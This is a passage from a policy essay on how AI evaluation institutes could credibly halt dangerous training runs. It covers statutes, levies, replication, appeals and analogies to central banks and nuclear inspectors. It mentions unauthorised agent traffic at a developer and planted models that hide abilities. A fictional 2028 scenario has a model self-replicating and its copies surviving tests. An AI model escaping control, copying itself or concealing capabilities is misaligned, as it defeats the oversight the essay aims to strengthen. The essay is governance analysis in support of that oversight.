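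The institutes have not committed to accepting one another's findings. Their international network compares methods and runs joint tests, but a British finding has no legal force in the United States or China. The institutes don't always agree even on easier questions, such as whether Chinese developers are catching up.

Politics can also stop institutes from checking each other's work. Read literally, Lutnick's June letter would have kept British testers away from Anthropic's models, because the testers too are foreign persons. The restrictions alarmed other countries enough that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to push back against talk of an American "kill switch", according to a Reuters report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reproduces. A draft House bill would have the United States develop AI standards with like-minded governments and expressly exclude China, according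 to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

Mutual recognition spares regulators from repeating each other's work, but aviation shows how easily it weakens. For decades, most regulators accepted the FAA's judgement on American aircraft. After the 737 MAX crashes, they insisted on checking for themselves. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, the European regulator in January 2021, and the Chinese regulator only in December 2021. Those regulators could all inspect the same aircraft and learn from two well-understood accidents. Institutes judging a half-trained model would have neither advantage, so their governments would probably want to repeat the most important tests before acting on a foreign verdict.

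Britain can press for closer cooperation when it leads the G20 in 2027. The group includes the United States, China and the EU, and so nearly all the governments that would need to agree to a halt. However, the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. A common format for reporting test results is a more realistic goal for one year than a shared power to stop training.

Cantwell suggests something smaller, a secure line between Washington and Beijing for serious AI incidents, modelled on the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow. The two governments could set it up without agreeing on a threshold or trusting each other's institutes. Either could warn the other that a system was out of control, but the recipient would still have to decide whether to believe the warning.

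## What design would make the judgement credible?

A judgement is credible if developers, other governments and the public have good reason to believe it whichever way it goes. People would come to ignore the verdicts of an institute that cleared every model or never cleared one.

Some made-up numbers show how much political pressure could matter. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous at some stage of training, and an institute flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Half the models it flags are then dangerous, and only about 1% of those it clears. If officials persuade it to drop half its findings against dangerous models, the share of cleared models that are dangerous rises to about 6%:

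(0.1 × 0.55) ÷ (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.064

Even an honest institute loses credibility if someone could be pressuring it, because outsiders who can't tell whether that is happening have to allow for it.

Outsiders also need some idea of how often the institute is wrong. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories and mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work without telling them. For example, someone could submit a model trained to hide a particular ability. An institute that found nine out of ten hidden abilities would have a track record before it called for a halt. It would be hard, though, to pass off a planted model as a leading developer's latest.

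### Ten protections and what they cost

| Protection | Failure it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A founding statute | A government can change the institute's tasks by announcement | The remit is slow to change when the risks do |
| Fixed terms for leaders | A government can replace a director who brings bad news | A poor director is hard to remove |
| A levy that companies don't control | A government can cut the budget, and voluntary donors can stop paying | Charges weigh most on small developers |
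| A right of access during training | Tests of a finished model come too late to stop the run | More people can leak the developer's secrets |
| Thresholds and responses written before the test | Somebody moves the pass mark to fit the result | Testers may find a danger that the plan didn't cover |
| A duty to publish, with a narrow exception for secrets | Officials can bury a finding | Some details may help attackers |
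| Replication by a second institute | Nobody notices one institute's mistake or bias | Testing takes longer and costs more |
| Limits on moving between institute and company | Staff go easy on a future employer | Fewer experts apply |
| Outside review of the institute's security | The institute leaks secrets or lets a model do damage | Reviewers take up time and see the secrets too |
| An appeal with a deadline | A mistaken halt drags on | The appeal body may overturn a correct finding |

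Many of these failures have already happened. In 2026 the American centre lost two directors and had to stop publishing most of its assessments, and AISI lost early access to some models.

The institute could have these protections without being part of a government department. The American board that oversees company auditors is a non-profit funded by compulsory fees set under a statute. An AI institute set up the same way might also avoid government salary caps.

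The statute should name loss of control as one of the institute's tasks but leave out the details of the tests, since those can go out of date within months.

The levy has to provide steady money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which is mainly about building evaluation capacity in Africa, argues that project grants can pay for good individual evaluations but don't sustain the staff who monitor models across updates. Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve the fees and budget, and outside auditors to check the accounts every year. The approval power would give politicians back some of the control that a levy is meant to remove, so the statute should probably set a minimum budget.

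A right of access will lead to disputes about what the institute needs to see. Under Kalkar and colleagues' design, a company that objects to a request in the evaluators' plan has to propose an alternative, and if the two sides can't agree, an independent arbiter makes a binding decision. For a training run, the arbiter would have to decide within days, or the developer could finish the run first.

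Recording the plan before testing also stops evaluators from choosing a pass mark after they see the result. They can still explore beyond the plan, but Kalkar and colleagues recommend that reports separate those findings from the planned tests. If the extra work revealed a danger nobody had planned for, a short emergency pause would give the institute time to write a proper test.

Secrecy exceptions are easy to abuse. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a good rule that officials may classify what a record contains but never the fact that it exists. They would also have to give a reason and a time limit for anything they withheld. The public would then at least know that the institute had judged a model, what it concluded and who was responsible.

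Replication helps most when the two institutes work differently, because institutes with the same tools tend to make the same mistakes. They should also be free to disagree in public. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking AI companies to admit several evaluation organisations and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ.

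Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that nobody should evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. It also seems reasonable to make evaluators wait perhaps a year before joining a company whose model they have judged. The institute could pay them during that time, which would be expensive but would put off fewer applicants than an unpaid wait.

The reviewers of the institute's security should be able to suspend a dangerous test. Before the July incident, AISI itself accepted the risk of giving agents open internet access, and an outsider might have refused.

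### Central banks and insulation from ministers

Central banks are the usual model for keeping politicians away from a technical decision. The US Federal Reserve has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause", as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains. One term ends every two years, so unless governors leave early, a president fills only two of the seven seats in a four-year term. The Federal Reserve also earns its own income, mostly from the bonds it holds. In Britain, ministers set the inflation target and the Bank of England sets the interest rate to meet it. A parliament could similarly decide how much risk to accept and leave an institute to apply that limit.

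Congress probably can't give the leaders of an AI institute the Federal Reserve's protections against dismissal. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in Trump v. Slaughter that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer and competition regulator, without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), similar protections at dozens of other agencies now look insecure. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which an institute founded in 2023 doesn't have.

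Even the Federal Reserve's governors have limited protection from dismissal. On the same day, the Court ruled 5 to 4 that Lisa Cook, a governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, could keep her seat because he hadn't given her enough notice or a chance to respond. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) notes that a president who established cause more carefully could still dismiss a governor.

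The Slaughter ruling may be another reason to separate testers from enforcers. It concerned an agency that makes binding rules and takes companies to court, so an institute that only tested and reported might have a better claim to protected terms. This is far from certain, because the Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, and demanding access to a training run may well count as that.

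Congress could also require Senate approval of the institute's leaders, a minimum number of members present for any decision, or a supermajority large enough to need a vote from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act. Congress could require a supermajority only for lifting a halt, so that a deadlock wouldn't let a dangerous run continue, but then a stubborn minority could keep a harmless run stopped.

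The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that Slaughter is a reason to build up private auditors and have a federal clearinghouse accredit them and assign their work. An opt-in industry fee would pay for it. Neutral assignment is a good idea, but the developer that most needs an audit might not opt in.

The public can't judge an institute by its results the way it can judge a central bank. Anyone can look up inflation and see whether the bank missed its target, but if an institute halts a training run, nobody finds out whether the model would have escaped. An institute may also have to act overnight, whereas central banks can meet every few weeks.

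### Accident investigators and findings without penalties

Accident investigations, like NASA's system for reporting near misses, separate the search for causes from punishment. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the UN aviation agency's standard for investigating crashes, makes preventing accidents the only purpose of an investigation and excludes assigning blame or liability. The U.S. Code goes further and bars the use of any part of the national accident board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages caused by the accident.

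The standard also requires investigators to be independent of the aviation regulator, produce a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to publish the final one within 12 months, according to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation. If they take longer, they must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. A country whose citizens were on board can appoint an expert to visit the scene and see the factual information that investigators release, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. A second AI institute could have a similar right to observe or, preferably, a right to repeat the tests.

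*Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal to apply this approach to incident reports under the EU AI Act by separating them from liability and creating independent investigators. A halt law could likewise keep a developer's warnings to the institute out of damages suits. Developers would have less reason to hide near misses, but people who suffered harm would have to find their own evidence.

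An AI institute can't separate its findings from penalties as cleanly as crash investigators can. Crash investigators explain something that has already happened, and regulators decide later whether to change the rules. An institute has to predict what a model could do, and a finding of danger may stop an expensive run the same day. The developer will see that as a penalty even if the law doesn't classify it as one. A 12-month deadline is also much too long when leading developers release a model about every two months.

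Governments can undermine this model too. ICAO is strengthening its rules because safety investigations ended early or were transferred to other bodies after some recent crashes that may have involved deliberate interference.

### Nuclear inspectors and access across borders

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into member countries to check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports a similar agency for AI. It points out that the IAEA's first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but grew into an extensive and intrusive system. The IAEA now includes 178 of the UN's 193 member countries. An AI inspectorate could similarly start with a few of the largest training runs.

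*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between nuclear and AI governance, finds that researchers are quite optimistic about adapting domestic nuclear safety rules. International inspections are harder to adapt. Nuclear inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but stealing a model by copying its weights leaves the originals in place. Inspectors could count chips instead, which would reveal a large training run but not what the model can do.

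A bigger problem is that the main nuclear treaty requires full inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, whose AI developers matter most, voluntarily accept limited inspections of civilian sites. The IAEA also can't punish a country that cheats. It can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

An agreement between rivals may be a better precedent. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors visit each other's missile sites. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. But the inspectors counted and identified missiles, which is much easier than agreeing on what a half-trained model can do.

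### "Who Can Say No?"

Most of these protections need legislation, which could take years. *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026) starts by asking developers to answer three questions publicly, which they could do immediately and by themselves. The questions are who inside the company can stop a system, who outside it checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check.

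Rosenbacke and colleagues would count an answer only if it contained four things:

- a named person who is responsible for the decision
- the date when the arrangement took effect or will do so
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that nobody has

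The last requirement is the most valuable, because it is easy to claim an untested power. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Institutes could answer the questions too. AISI could report that it stopped all its own test runs within an hour of the alert in July, but it couldn't name anyone at the institute with the authority to stop a developer's training run.

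Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a supervisor inside each company, paid from a shared fund, with the authority to stop the company from starting a training run above a set amount of computation, releasing a model above a set capability level, or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. A contract could create this authority before any law did, but a company facing an expensive halt could withdraw from the contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting oversight will need a statute.

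The paper proposes that companies publish two numbers for every new generation of models: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team needed to finish a review defined in advance. A long review isn't necessarily a good one, so the paper treats the numbers as a warning sign, not a measure of safety. Its main concern is "review debt", meaning important questions about one generation that are still open when work on the next begins. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised agent traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A company releasing a model every two months could launch another in that time.

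The paper also proposes an independent body to judge the answers. It would have five to seven members with three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove a member. It would publish its first judgements within eight weeks of the deadline for answers and update them every six months. The body would dissolve if no company or investment fund took part within two years.

A levy on participating AI companies and large investors would fund the body, and nobody could contribute more than 20% of its budget. It would therefore need at least five contributors. If it had only five and one left, the other four couldn't cover the budget without breaking the rule. Including investors makes this less likely, but a compulsory levy would be safer.

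The body wouldn't test models, so its approval would be weak evidence that a model was safe. A company could name the right person, test its stop button and still set its threshold much too high. The paper lists fifty older safeguards, from football referees to nuclear launch keys, but describes them as illustrations, not as evidence that the same methods would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review. The four requirements are still an easy and useful way to check whether anyone has real authority to stop a system.

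### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Mingyan Liu's October 2026 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, addresses a problem in the American system. Under President Trump's June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps design the secret hacking tests and then decides which models meet the threshold, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake.

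Liu would give the testing to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These non-profits already do classified work, and their contracts restrict what they can do for anyone but their government sponsors. For each threshold, they would report that a model exceeds it, doesn't exceed it, or is "undetermined", and the NSA's director would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish the criteria for becoming one of the trusted partners that get early access to powerful models.

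A fuller copy of the memo, in the Federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), estimates that the testing would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The centres would start with about 15 to 30 evaluations a year. If they kept to that number, each evaluation would cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million after the first year.

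Liu doesn't want to give the work to CAISI, the American AI centre, partly because its budget is too small. But even the lowest of these estimates is twice CAISI's usual budget, so Congress could fix that problem with the same money. Liu also argues, more persuasively, that the order keeps authority with the national security agencies, which are unlikely to hand secret tests to a public-facing body.

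Letting testers say "undetermined" is an improvement, because honest testers will often be unsure. However, the memo doesn't say what should happen to an undetermined model, which depends on who bears the burden of proof. The research centres would be less independent of the government than of companies, because they are sponsored by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The memo concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated". To justify a halt based on loss of control, the tests would also have to cover much more than hacking.

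### One training run, from first warning to appeal

Suppose a country has adopted all ten protections by 2028. Its parliament has set the accepted level of risk, its institute tests models every eight weeks during training, and a separate regulator can order a halt. A register records who makes each decision. A fictional developer, Larkfield, is planning a large training run.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | Who decides |
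|---|---|---|
| 14 January | After a public consultation, the institute publishes its test plan and the threshold. If the model shows all four skills it would need to copy itself and survive, training stops until Larkfield shows that continuing is safe. | The institute's director sets the threshold, and the head of the regulator approves the response |
| 1 March | Training starts. | Larkfield's head of research |
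| 26 April | In the first test, the model lacks two of the four skills. Training continues. | The institute's lead evaluator |
| 23 May | Larkfield's monitoring shows model weights going to an unknown server. The company reports this within hours, and training pauses for up to seven days. | The regulator's duty officer |
| 27 May | The server turns out to be a new backup machine that an engineer forgot to register. Training resumes. | The regulator's duty officer, on the lead evaluator's advice |
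| 21 June | In the second test, the model shows three skills but fails all ten attempts to keep its copies running. Training continues. | The institute's lead evaluator |
| 12 July | A second institute, in another country, reports on its own test of the June version. The copies survived in 3 of 40 attempts. | The second institute's lead evaluator |
| 13 July | Training halts, and Larkfield has to lock away its saved copies of the model. | The institute's director confirms the finding, and the head of the regulator orders the halt |
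| 20 July | The institute publishes the result but withholds the successful method for a year. | The institute's director |
| 27 July | Larkfield appeals, arguing that the simulated cloud company lacked the fraud checks that real ones use. | Larkfield's chief executive |
| 17 August | The appeal panel keeps the halt in place but orders a new test with fraud checks by 31 August. | The chair of the three-member panel |

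The warning in May was a false alarm, but the duty officer was right to act on it because nobody could rule out on 23 May that the model was copying itself. If Larkfield was renting 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each and couldn't use them for anything else, the pause cost it $2.4 million a day, or nearly $10 million in all. Larkfield's own staff had reported the problem, and they might hesitate next time if the company always bore the full cost. The levy could repay part of the cost when a developer reports promptly and the alarm proves false.

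The institute's mistake in June was more serious. The lead evaluator followed the published plan, but the plan called for too few attempts, and nobody had objected to it in January. If the model's copies had an 8% chance of surviving each attempt, there would be a 43% chance that ten attempts would all fail (0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43), but only about a 4% chance that forty would. Writing a test in advance stops people from changing the pass mark later, but it doesn't ensure that the test is good.

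Larkfield therefore trained the model for another 22 days after it had crossed the threshold. Larkfield's containment and some luck, not the first institute, prevented an escape. The second institute caught the error because it used its own tools and made more attempts. If it had repeated the first institute's plan, it would have had a good chance of missing the danger too.

The appeal panel has to decide whether the institute followed its plan and whether the evidence supports the finding. It can't choose a different threshold, because that would let three unelected people change how much risk the country accepts. Larkfield's point about the fraud checks is fair, and it might have been enough to lift the halt under a law that required the institute to show danger. But here the model has shown all four skills in a test, so Larkfield has to show that continuing is safe.

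By the time of the ruling, the halt has lasted 35 days and cost Larkfield $84 million at the same rental price. The law also has to specify what happens if the panel misses its deadline. If training could resume automatically, Larkfield would have a reason to drag out the hearing. If the halt continued, the panel would have little reason to hurry. The government could instead pay for Larkfield's idle chips from the day after the deadline, provided Larkfield hadn't caused the delay. That would give officials a reason to keep the panel properly staffed, without restarting the training of a model that might be dangerous.
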